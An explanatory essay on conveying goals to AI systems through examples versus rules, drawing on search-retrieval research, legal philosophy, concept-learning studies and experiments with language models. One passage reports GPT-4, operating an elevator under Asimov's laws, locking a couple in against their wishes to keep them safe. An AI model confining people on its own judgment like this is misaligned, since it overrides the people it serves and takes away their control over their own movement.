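# Specifying what we want from AI systems by examples rather than by rules

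## What it means to specify a goal by examples

Specifying a goal by examples means giving a computer system cases to generalise from instead of a rule. A person marks cases as good or bad, compares them in pairs, or demonstrates the behaviour they want, and the system generalises from these examples. Researchers have built search systems that take goals this way since the 1960s. Developers of AI systems that write text now rely heavily on examples, because much of what people want from these systems is hard to put into words.

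A shop that wants an AI system to "answer customers well" could write a rule: be polite, give accurate information, and solve the problem in the first reply if you can. The rule applies to every message, but it needs interpreting. It doesn't specify what to do when the accurate answer will upset the customer, or whether solving the problem can include a refund two days after the deadline. Alternatively, the shop could supply ten old replies, six marked good and four marked bad. These show a lot that the rule leaves out, such as how warm a good reply sounds and how much detail it includes. But if the six good replies all happen to be short and about late parcels, while the four bad ones are long and about refunds, someone who sees only these replies can't tell whether the shop dislikes long replies, the way its staff handled refunds, or something else.

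The shop's intended goal is what it wants from replies to all messages, including those it has not looked at. A reply it labels as fitting the goal is a positive example, and one it labels as not fitting is a counterexample. The shop has already dealt with those ten customers, so the labels are only useful for future messages. The question is therefore when a set of examples conveys the intended goal for cases that nobody has labelled.

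### How a search system takes examples

Search has the longest experimental record on this question. A person types a query, a short text that stands in for the information they need. The system returns documents, which can be anything in the collection, including web pages and images. The person judges which documents are relevant, meaning they help meet the need, and the system uses those judgments to revise the query and search again. This cycle is called relevance feedback, and *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) dates it to the mid-1960s.

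The case for specifying a goal by examples is that recognising what you want is easier than describing it. *A survey on the use of relevance feedback for information access systems* (Ruthven and Lalmas, 2003) recounts how early researchers noticed that searchers had trouble stating exactly what they needed but knew a useful document when they saw one. Some requests can't be stated exactly at all. A database can use a rule to answer "Which British MPs are women?", but no single list of documents is the correct response to a request for the causes of women's weak representation in UK politics. In an image search demonstration in Stanford NLP's *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback*, a user enters the query "bike" and picks out four of the returned images. The next set contains a much higher share of the right kind, although the user never described that kind in words. Stanford NLP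 also notes that people who look through results may come to understand their own need differently. The intended goal can therefore shift while the person is still giving examples of it.

Marking a document as relevant or not also doesn't record the reason. In the lecture *Vector Space Model*, Arguello separates topical relevance, which only requires a document to be on the subject of the query, from user relevance, which covers everything else, such as how recent the document is or how hard it is to read. A searcher who rejects an article because it is ten years old marks it the same way as one who rejects it because it is off the subject.

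### Precision, recall and average precision

Researchers have to score search results to find out whether feedback helps. Precision is the proportion of returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the proportion of all the relevant documents in the collection that the system returned. If a collection holds four relevant documents and a search returns five documents, three of them relevant, precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Techniques that raise one tend to lower the other, as Singhal notes in *Modern Information Retrieval* (2001). For example, a system that returned the whole collection would have perfect recall and almost no precision.

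Neither measure depends on the order of the results, and order matters to anyone who reads from the top. Average precision takes it into account. In the definition in Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, one goes down the ranked list, notes the precision at each point where a relevant document appears, adds these values up and divides by the number of relevant documents in the collection. A relevant document that the search never returns counts as zero. If the three relevant documents above sit at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the calculation is

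(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5 + 0) / 4 = 0.65

If they sit at ranks 3, 4 and 5, it is

(1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.36

Precision and recall are the same in both cases. Researchers usually average the result over many queries to get mean average precision. They need many queries because a single system's score normally varies widely, from 0.1 on one information need to 0.7 on another, according to Stanford NLP.

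### Texts as lists of numbers

A search system of this kind compares texts by turning each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest scheme, each word in the vocabulary has its own position in the list, and the number there is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it does not. Arguello gives an example with a vocabulary of three words, in the order dog, man, bite. The text "dog bite man" becomes [1, 1, 1], "dog bite" becomes [1, 0, 1], and the query "man dog" becomes [1, 1, 0].

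The inner product measures how similar two vectors are by multiplying the numbers that share a position and adding up the results. For the query and "dog bite man" this gives 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 2, and for the query and "dog bite" it gives 1×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 1. When the vectors contain only ones and zeros, the inner product is the number of words the two texts share, so the system ranks "dog bite man" first.

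Long documents score too high on this measure because they contain more words of every kind. The usual correction is to use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the query and "dog bite", the cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

Practical systems also replace the ones and zeros with weights. A common weight is the number of times a word occurs in the document multiplied by the logarithm of N/df, where N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number that contain the word. Arguello gives the example of a plot description of the film *Rocky* in a collection of 230,721 documents. The word "rocky" occurs 19 times in the description and gets a weight of 96.72. The word "for" occurs 7 times but gets only 4.75, because about half the documents in the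 collection contain it.

A query in this scheme is a very short document, which Stanford NLP's *Queries as vectors* treats as the scheme's main attraction. Because queries and documents are the same kind of object, a system can revise a query by doing arithmetic on the documents a searcher has marked. The best-known method, Rocchio's formula, moves the query towards the average relevant document and away from the average non-relevant one.

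The conversion also loses information. "Man bite dog" has the same vector as "dog bite man". A searcher who wanted only stories in which the man bites the dog could mark hundreds of positive examples and counterexamples without any effect, because the system has the same numbers for both. Ruthven and Lalmas make the general point that an index represents the components of a message but loses the message. Examples can convey a goal only through features that the system's numbers record.

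### From SMART to present search

Many of these ideas come from the SMART retrieval system, which Gerard Salton designed in the early 1960s and developed with his students, first at Harvard and then at Cornell. It was a test-bed for retrieval techniques for about 30 years, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Gerard Salton*. Also in the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon's group at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, developed a method for evaluating retrieval systems that Singhal described as still in use forty years later.

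Rocchio and Salton (1965), in *Information search optimization and interactive retrieval techniques*, argued that users should help determine the search strategy because one-shot keyword searches normally produced poor results. Rocchio published experiments with relevance feedback the same year. The results were very positive, though Harman notes in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques* that the test collection was very small.

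Donna Harman worked in the SMART laboratory at Cornell in the mid to late 1960s, and in *Information Retrieval* (2019) she recalls that the group expected its ranking algorithms to transform the field soon. When she returned to retrieval in the mid-1980s, Boolean search dominated commercial services. In a Boolean search, the user writes a rule by joining keywords with AND, OR and NOT, and the system returns exactly the documents that satisfy it. The advantages Arguello lists include that users can easily see why the system returned a document and can control how broad the query is. In 1990 Salton and Buckley wrote that nobody had yet used relevance feedback on a large scale in a working service, apart from some special-purpose applications.

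In 1992, Harman started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which gave researchers large shared collections to test on. Around the same time, researchers developed pseudo-relevance feedback, in which the system assumes that its own top results are relevant without anyone checking. Ranked retrieval then moved to the web. By Singhal's account, web search from 1996 to 1998 ran on algorithms from this research, before engines began to use the links between pages. Many search engines now compare texts using vectors computed by a neural network instead of word counts. Search engines also learn from what users click on, so users still supply examples, though few deliberately mark results as relevant.

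### Examples in present AI systems

A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its predictions fit a huge body of text. It writes by making these predictions one after another.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer, or stage of its calculation, while it processes text. Researchers can compare it with other lists by inner product, as they can with a document vector. Training determines what each position in the list responds to, whereas the positions in a word-count vector have meanings assigned in advance.

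Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's internal numbers, so the effect remains when the data are no longer present.

People now use examples to specify goals for AI systems in four main ways:

- A user can put examples in the prompt, the text that a model processes before it answers, and the model follows their pattern without any change to its internal numbers.
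- Developers can fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which are samples of the behaviour they want it to reproduce.
- Researchers can run two contrasting sets of texts through a model and compute a steering vector, a direction that they then add to the model's activations to change its behaviour.
- Judges can pick the better of two answers many times over, and developers can train a model on these pairwise preferences, often by way of a reward model that scores answers.

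The shop's ten replies would be enough for the first three with little extra work, but the fourth would require pairs of replies to the same customer.

### Why the old experiments still matter

All four methods raise the question that the shop faced. Retrieval researchers were unusually well placed to study it because their test collections already included relevance judgments. They could give a system a few of the judgments, hold back the others, and measure how well the examples had conveyed the rest of the goal. Salton and Buckley did this with twelve feedback methods on each of six collections. Assuming that a searcher had judged the top 15 documents, they built a new query from those judgments. They then scored the old and new queries on the collection with those 15 documents removed.

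That last step is essential. Harman explains that a naive comparison generally shows a spectacular improvement, but a significant part of it comes from documents the searcher has already marked. If those documents move from ranks 1, 4 and 8 to ranks 1, 2 and 4, the score rises even though the searcher has gained nothing. The shop would make the equivalent mistake if it tested its AI system on the same ten replies.

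The scores from this period don't indicate how well search works today. Salton and Buckley's collections ranged from 1,033 to 12,684 documents. Measures with the same name have also been calculated differently. Singhal describes average precision as the mean of the precision at fixed levels of recall, such as 10% and 20%, which gives different numbers from the calculation above. The comparisons within each experiment are more durable. They show whether additional examples helped, whether counterexamples did, and when feedback made a search worse, which Salton and Buckley warn can easily happen.

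Even these comparisons need some care when applied to language models. A search system ranks existing documents, so researchers can in principle judge every one and count what the system missed. But a language model writes new text, and nobody can list in advance all the good replies it might have written.

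## Deciding between examples, rules and both

The shop could give its AI system a written rule, its ten marked replies, or a rule with some of the replies attached. The best choice depends on how much of its goal the shop can put into words and how much a set of examples would convey.

### Needs that people can't state

Reference librarians often have to help people who can't say exactly what they want. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1968) interviewed librarians and information specialists about how they do this, and distinguished four levels of need. A visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction, which Taylor thought probably couldn't be put into words. A conscious need is a rambling mental description. A formalized need is a clear statement of the question. A compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, adapted to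 what they think its files can provide.

Visitors tend to open with the compromised need, sometimes by asking for a particular kind of document, and the librarian has to work back to the need behind it. One librarian recalled a visitor who was interested in "contact terminals", a term the librarian found vague. The visitor rejected the spring terminals used in plugs and jacks, and then soldered terminals, because he meant the wrapped type. He could judge each candidate before he had given a usable description. He also corrected the librarian in words, which a searcher who only marks documents can't do.

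The information scientist Nicholas Belkin proposed an explanation for this difficulty in 1980, and Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) used it to design a search system in *ASK for Information Retrieval*. ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge". Their hypothesis is that people search because they have noticed a gap or inconsistency in what they know, and that they generally can't specify what would resolve it. Most search systems nevertheless treat the query as a description of the ideal document. Someone with wilting tomato plants can't describe a document about the fungus responsible if they have never heard of that fungus.

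Robert Oddy had already built an experimental program, THOMAS, that needed no query. It showed users documents and revised its estimate of what interested them based on their reactions. For the new design, the three researchers added another input, interviews with people about the problem they were trying to solve. The researchers judged by intuition that matching a query to documents suited the needs of only two of the 35 people in their study.

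These studies support the claim that people often can't specify what they need, but offer less support for the claim that they will recognise it. The visitor asking about terminals knew his subject, but the tomato grower might reject the one useful article because its title names an unfamiliar fungus. Examples are most promising when the person choosing them can already judge cases well.

### What a rule adds

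A person can also know exactly what they want and still fail to convey it by example. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son the rule that men and boys must take off their hats when they enter a church. Another takes off his own hat as he enters and tells his son that this is the right way to behave.

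The second boy has to work out which parts of the performance matter. He might wonder whether he must use the same hand, do it slowly, or put the hat under the seat. His father may have a clear view on all of these, but the demonstration doesn't convey it, so the boy has to rely on common sense and his knowledge of what adults consider important. The first boy has much less to guess, because the rule states which features matter and he can apply it without asking again.

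Hart then argues that the contrast between rules and examples is less sharp than it looks. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. To decide about the toy, someone has to judge whether it resembles an ordinary car closely enough in the respects that matter, which is much as they would apply an example. The rule's wording still helps, because it sets firmer limits than a past case would on which features to consider.

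Hart thinks the uncertainty arises because general words have unclear borders and because lawmakers can't foresee every case. The second problem leaves lawmakers' aims unsettled as well as their wording. The people who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars, but they had never weighed quiet against the pleasure children get from toy cars. Legal scholars disagree about what Hart meant by the "open texture" of law. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton (2023) traces the term to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it in 1945 for a feature of language, and argues that Hart was describing something different.

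Better wording can reduce the uncertainty that comes from language, but somebody has to decide about the toy car before either a rule or an example can convey the decision. One advantage of examples is that a person who has to label the toy car must make up their mind.

Lawmakers could instead fix a strict definition in advance, such as "anything with wheels and a motor". Hart objects that they would then be settling future cases without knowing what those cases are, and that the definition can ban things they would have wanted to allow. He thinks fixed rules work where one easily identified feature nearly always outweighs everything else. Killing is his main example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to state. Fixed rules also suit matters such as which side of the road to drive on, where the choice is unimportant but everyone needs to know what it is.

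In other areas, cases vary too much for detailed rules to be written in advance. The law on negligence requires "reasonable care", and courts make that standard more definite by ruling on particular cases. A legislature may also require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leave a specialist body to work out what that means.

### Written rules for AI systems

AI developers have run into the same difficulty. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. When it later learned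 that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that confinement might now do more harm than good. Either decision is defensible under the first law.

The researchers then measured how often models disagree about what a rule requires. They took 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for training its Claude models, and reworded each as a direct requirement. Five language models judged whether the AI's answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models' verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were split in more than 85%.

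Unanimity among five model judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from the usual reading in only 13% of conversations, the five would still disagree in about half of them. The variation between rules is therefore more informative than the overall level of agreement, and suggests that some rules are much harder to apply consistently than others.

Next, He and colleagues gave all five models the same instructions for reading a rule, adapted from principles judges use to interpret statutes. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly and keep to its text, and another was to read it broadly and follow its purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Most of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule on minimising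 assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

Greater agreement doesn't show that the models now read the rules as intended, since five models can make the same mistake. Further instructions also have a limit because, as Hart pointed out, principles of interpretation are themselves general rules that need interpreting. Courts can also use their earlier decisions, which narrow the acceptable readings of a law. A developer can do something similar by attaching decided cases to a rule.

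### Definitions against examples

How much would those cases add? Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how well one language model can convey a concept to another, and what difference examples make. Their test has four steps:

1. A first model, the transmitter, receives a prompt such as a request to judge whether a joke ends with a surprise. It labels a set of texts "yes" or "no".
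2. A second model, the receiver, sees 30 of the labelled texts without the prompt, and writes a prompt that would account for the labels.
3. The transmitter applies this reconstructed prompt to held-out texts, which are texts that the receiver has not seen.
4. The researchers compare these labels with the ones that the original prompt produces on the same texts.

They compare labels because a reconstructed prompt can resemble the original in its wording and still be useless on new texts. The score is the mutual information between the two sets of labels, m and m′:

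I(m; m′) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of texts that get label a under the original prompt and label b under the reconstructed one, and the sum runs over the four combinations of "yes" and "no". The score is 0 bits if the two sets of labels are unrelated, and 1 bit if they are identical and half the texts get a "yes". When labels are split evenly, agreement on 90% of texts gives 0.53 bits, and agreement on 62.5% gives 0.046. A prompt that produces "no" for every text scores zero, because its labels contain no information.

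The researchers ran this test with 14 models on 1,270 criteria for judging texts in eight domains, including humour, peer review and patents. The models had between 1.2 billion and 73 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each criterion, the researchers fitted a curve to show how recovery changed as models became more capable. As a benchmark, they used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The criteria fell into three classes.

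| Recovery as models become more capable | Number of criteria | Characteristic content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the benchmark | 321 | Patterns in a short stretch of text | A joke's setup and punchline |
| Still rising | 884 | Structure of the whole text | Consistency of an invented world |
| Levels off below the benchmark | 65 | Identity and social groups | A distinctive comic persona |

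The middle row is partly a forecast, because these models had not yet fully conveyed those criteria. The classes of some criteria are also uncertain. When the researchers resampled the data, 163 of the 1,270 criteria had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same class. The plateau for the last 65 was more robust. It remained when the receiver saw 90 labelled texts instead of 30, and when the researchers tried GPT-5.6, a much more capable model than the original 14.

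People can convey many of these concepts to each other. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28 of those. For example, trained annotators reached 0.72 when identifying whom a dark joke targets, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached only 0.19 when judging the originality of a comic premise. So people who say they know originality when they see it may be recognising different things.

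Definitions and explanations conveyed most of what these models could convey. For models with 7 billion parameters, an explanation was the most effective kind of message for 47% of the concepts. For models with 70 billion, a combination of name, definition, explanation and examples worked best for 66%. This comparison doesn't show how much the examples contributed, so the researchers also measured the effect of adding examples to a definition.

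In one version, covering 236 criteria, a model searched for examples that would bring the transmitter's labels closer to those on which two larger models agreed. It kept an example only if it helped on one set of texts and did no harm on a second. Average recovery was 0.046 bits with the definition alone and 0.048 with the examples added. The search found no useful example for 131 of the criteria, but even if the entire gain came from the other 105, it would average only about 0.005 bits each. Three criteria improved by more than the expected noise on both evaluation models, when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. They concerned comic delivery and timing, surprise, and conflict as a source of news value.

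A larger test used 449 criteria and four real texts for each, two that the transmitter had labelled "yes" and two "no". Recovery rose by an average of 0.006 bits across two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B, and fell slightly in some others. Part of the gain came from criteria for which Llama-70B, given only a definition, had answered "no" to every held-out text. There were 121 of these, and adding the four examples led it to give some "yes" answers for 39 of them. No method of selecting or writing examples did better than picking labelled texts arbitrarily.

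Requiring the receiver to write a rule would lose anything that only examples can convey, so the researchers also let it pass on labelled texts instead. With Llama-70B, the rule recovered 0.043 bits, four texts recovered 0.030, and all 30 texts recovered 0.036. Four texts with scrambled labels still recovered 0.025 bits, so very little of what these examples conveyed depended on which ones were labelled "yes".

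These results conflict with earlier research, which typically found that examples in a prompt help. The models may already have known many of the concepts. Every criterion in the tests of added examples also came with a name and a definition, which the tomato grower doesn't have. In most versions, the labels came from a language model, often the transmitter itself. Such labels largely repeat what the model already took the definition to mean, whereas the shop's labels could correct a misunderstanding.

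One version of the experiment did use labels with an independent basis. Models had to recognise the work of 12 humour writers, given either six pieces by the writer and six by others, or a description of the writer's voice. Among the largest models, examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points over a description of the same length, less than the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as the gain that would count. So correct labels alone didn't give examples a clear advantage. However, a language model had written the descriptions after reading the writers' work, and someone without a collection of that work couldn't have produced them.

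### Combining rules, reasons and cases

Developers can also start with rules and generate examples from them. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave. They selected groups of 8 to 13 rules. For each group, one language model wrote requests designed to provoke a violation, a second answered them, and a third checked the answers. An answer that broke a rule became a counterexample. The model to be trained was then given the rules and wrote a compliant answer to the same request, which became the positive example.

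The method concentrates on cases where a model is likely to break a rule, and the two answers to a request are often similar apart from the violation. Training on a few hundred pairs per group of rules raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the gains did not come simply from more refusals. But one language model labelled which answers broke the rules, and another scored compliance. If both applied a vague rule wrongly, the trained model would learn the error from the examples and the score might not reveal it.

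The main documents developers write for their models now combine several kinds of guidance. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI's Model Spec gives reasons for many of its rules and illustrates them with sample requests, each followed by good and bad answers.

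The reasons are useful in cases that the writers did not foresee. Someone who knows that the park bans vehicles to keep it quiet has grounds for treating a silent toy car differently from a noisy one. A list of permitted and forbidden vehicles might not include toys. Reasons can still conflict, as quiet and children's enjoyment do here, and a decided case shows which one the writers put first.

### Choosing for a particular task

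The shop doesn't have to choose one form for the whole job. It can go through the parts of its goal in this order:

1. Check that there is a goal to convey. Two members of staff should label the same replies separately. If they often disagree, the shop needs to settle the disagreement or decide whose judgment counts, because neither a rule nor a set of examples can convey both views at once.
2. Use a fixed rule where one easily identified feature nearly always decides the matter. A ban on giving a customer's address to anyone else is a good candidate. Any exceptions should be few enough to list.
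3. For everything else, try a definition with a short explanation. Someone who did not write it should apply it to replies that the writer has already labelled, without seeing the labels. If the two sets of labels match, extra examples are unlikely to add much.
4. Attach cases where the definition works for ordinary replies but readers apply it differently at the edges. A refund policy might need a request that arrives two days late because of a postal strike, and another that is late because the customer forgot. Each case should come with the decision and the reason for it.
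5. Rely mainly on examples where staff agree on the labels but none of their definitions reproduces them. The right degree of warmth in a reply may be like this. Staff should do the labelling themselves, and they should keep some of the labelled replies back for testing.

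## Working out which goals fit the same examples

Suppose the shop picks out a dozen good replies that are all short, polite and cited, meaning that each one links to the part of the shop's policy it relies on. A good reply might need all three features, or it might need only two, one or none, and the shop may have picked replies that happened to have the others. That makes eight possible rules, one for each combination of required features. All eight fit the dozen replies, and all eight would still fit if the shop added a thousand more replies with the same three features.

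### Version spaces

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method for keeping track of the rules that remain. It starts with a set of candidate rules and deletes those that conflict with each new example, so that at every stage it holds all the rules that still fit. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. If H is the set of candidate rules and D is the set of labelled examples, the version space is

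V = {h in H : h(x) = y for every example (x, y) in D}

Here x is a reply, y is the label the shop gave it, and h(x) is the label rule h gives it. The example set is ambiguous if V contains two rules that label some other reply differently.

The shop can shrink its version space by labelling three more replies:

| Reply | Label | What this reveals about the rule | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen short, polite, cited replies | Good | Nothing | 8 |
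| Short, polite, uncited | Bad | It requires a citation | 4 |
| Short, cited, rude | Bad | It requires politeness | 2 |
| Long, polite, cited | Good | It doesn't require shortness | 1 |

These three labels are informative because each reply lacks exactly one feature shared by the original dozen. A bad label on a long, rude, uncited reply would have ruled out only the rule with no requirements and left the other seven.

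The shop reaches a single rule only because it considered just eight to begin with, all of them lists of requirements. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of reply, and if a rule could sort those kinds into good and bad in any way, there would be 2⁸ = 256 rules. The shop has labelled four of the kinds, so 2⁴ = 16 rules would still fit. Each unlabelled kind would be good under half of those 16 rules and bad under the other half, so the shop would learn nothing about it from the labels.

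A textbook section, *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, calls this sort of restriction a language bias, because the language for writing rules cannot express some of them. A preference bias instead allows every rule but ranks some above others. Decision trees, for example, can represent any way of sorting the replies, and a program that learns them chooses small trees over large ones.

A restriction can also exclude the right rule. If the shop next marks a long, rude, cited reply as good, perhaps because the customer enjoyed the joke, no rule is left and the version space is empty. The textbook notes that this happens easily. An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong. The shop may have mislabelled a reply, or its real rule may be something like "cited, and either polite or funny", which isn't one of the eight.

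There is no such warning when the examples share a feature that nobody listed. If one staff member wrote every good reply, that person's habits are a confound, a feature that accompanies the intended one and that a system can learn instead. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the same problem in the text that language models learn from. When two words always occur together in the same order, a model can attribute their effect to either word or to both, and all three explanations fit the data.

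### Why examples alone never settle the rule

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the problem is general. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If the date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date, and examining more emeralds now can't show which prediction is right. The shop's examples have the same problem, because no reply from this year can exclude the rule "be polite until 31 December".

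Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and gets every step right up to 1000. Asked to continue, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes this follows the same rule as before. The teacher can correct these steps, but the longer series will also fit more than one rule.

Spangher and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether one language model could reconstruct another's prompt from labelled texts. They accept that infinitely many rules can fit a finite set of examples. Their test works only because the two models share a restricted set of possible concepts. They also assume that any two different rules sometimes disagree, so the chance that a wrong rule fits every example shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

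As examples are added, the chance that a rival rule fits them all shrinks at a rate that depends on how often it agrees with the intended rule. A rule that agrees on 90% of texts has a 0.9³⁰ chance of fitting 30 randomly chosen examples, or about 4%. For a rule that agrees on 99%, the chance is about 74%. A rule that differs only on texts outside the collection from which the examples are drawn, as "grue" does, will fit any number of examples.

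### The size principle

People nevertheless learn from a handful of examples, and often draw the same conclusion. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, studied this with a game about numbers up to 100. Eight people saw one or four numbers that a computer program accepted, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't, although "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" fit the four examples just as well.

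Tenenbaum's explanation is that a program that accepted all even numbers would be unlikely to produce four powers of two by chance. If someone draws n examples at random from the numbers that fit a rule h, the probability of getting a particular set X is

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

where |h| is the number of numbers that fit the rule. If any of the examples doesn't fit, the probability is 0. This is the size principle, and it favours the narrower of two rules that both fit. There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100. A single example favours the powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1.

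On its own, the size principle favors rules that are too narrow. A rule that covers only 2, 8, 16 and 64 is narrower than "powers of two" and beats it by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People ignore this rule because it is contrived. Tenenbaum represents this with a prior, P(h), the probability of a rule before any examples. The probability after seeing the examples is proportional to P(X | h) × P(h), so the contrived rule loses if people initially consider it less than about a fifth as likely as "powers of two". The size principle therefore doesn't solve Goodman's problem. It works when the person giving the examples and the person learning from them already agree about which rules are natural.

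When there is little evidence, the best prediction combines several rules. Tenenbaum's model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that a new number fits. After the single example 16, many rules remain plausible, so the model's predictions are spread across many numbers, as people's ratings were. The model's fit to the ratings was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A version that always used the narrowest rule scored 0.47, and one that ignored how many numbers each rule covers scored 0.74.

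People also depart from this ideal, and the order of the examples can change which goal they infer. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people saw the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 one at a time. In this order, people tended to settle on numbers around 30 and keep that answer, although the later examples suggested multiples of three. When 31 came second to last, they settled on multiples of three and disregarded the 31.

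### Who picked the examples

The size principle assumes that somebody drew the examples from the cases that fit the goal. Suppose instead that the system proposed 2, 8, 16 and 64, and a person who wanted even numbers answered "yes" to each. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both predict four yeses with certainty, so the answers don't change the odds between them. The examples are all powers of two because the system chose them that way, which is no evidence about what the person wants.

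In relevance feedback, a searcher can usually mark only the documents that the system returned. If a search for "bike" returns only road bikes, a searcher who marks four of them as relevant hasn't rejected mountain bikes. Similarly, judges who compare two answers from a language model can choose only between those two.

If a manager searched the shop's whole archive for a dozen good replies and found only short ones, their length suggests that the shop wants short replies. If the manager simply approved a dozen replies from someone who never writes more than three sentences, their length isn't evidence of what the shop wants. The replies and their labels would look the same in both cases, so the shop needs to record how it collected them.

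### Which rule language models choose

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested what language models do when the examples in a prompt fit two rules. The examples were sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum", labelled X or Y. The label might depend on whether the subject was human or on whether the location was indoors. Models and people predicted each sentence's label and then saw the correct answer, for up to 20 sentences.

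OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model trained with human feedback, identified the intended feature more accurately than the human participants did. Every model still fell well short of an ideal learner, which guesses until only one rule fits the examples and then makes no mistakes. In another test, the participants saw one sentence labeled X, one labeled Y, and an instruction with the key feature blanked out. They scored 100% when the hidden feature was negation, apparently because a "not" stood out to all of them. The models had no such preference, so the two examples did not convey the rule to them.

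Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on 272 sets of ambiguous examples from four of the six tasks. This improved its performance on the other two tasks, where it did as well as text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not help.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) looked at which features models prefer. In one prompt of 16 reviews, the positive ones were all about films and labelled 1, while the negative ones were all about restaurants and labelled 0. They then tested the models on reviews where sentiment and topic pointed to different labels, such as praise for a restaurant. Both GPT-3 models they tested strongly favoured sentiment over topic. When comparing two pieces of text, davinci tended to rely on superficial features such as shared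 words, while text-davinci-002 relied on meaning.

A preference like this is useful when it matches what the user wants. To see what happens when it doesn't, Si and colleagues tried to steer the models towards the less obvious feature. Text-davinci-002 followed that feature in 30.5% of test cases at first, where 50% would mean no preference. Four changes to the prompt raised the figure, on average across tasks:

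| Change to the prompt | Cases that follow the intended feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Some examples that fit only the intended rule | 51.6% |
| An instruction that states the rule | 54.7% |
| Labels that name the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 64.3% |

Examples that logically excluded the wrong rule had slightly less effect than changing the label words. A version space would have dropped that rule after one conflicting example, but these models seem to have treated the examples as weak evidence against a strong prior preference for it.

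Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues later gave Tenenbaum's number game to five models in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025). They found little sign of the size principle when they simply asked whether a number belonged. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" for 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o could identify the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly, but it didn't apply this knowledge to the game unprompted. Its answers came close to people's when the prompt listed those properties, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. Its answers showed a similar trend when the prompt instead included two worked examples that reasoned from such properties.

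*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found the opposite error in OpenAI's o1-mini. After a single example, it rarely accepted any other number, whereas people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a property with the example. After four examples, its answers fit Tenenbaum's model about as well as people's did. So the same few examples can lead one AI model to infer a rule that is much too broad and another to infer a rule that is much too narrow. The AI models tested in these two studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may make different errors.

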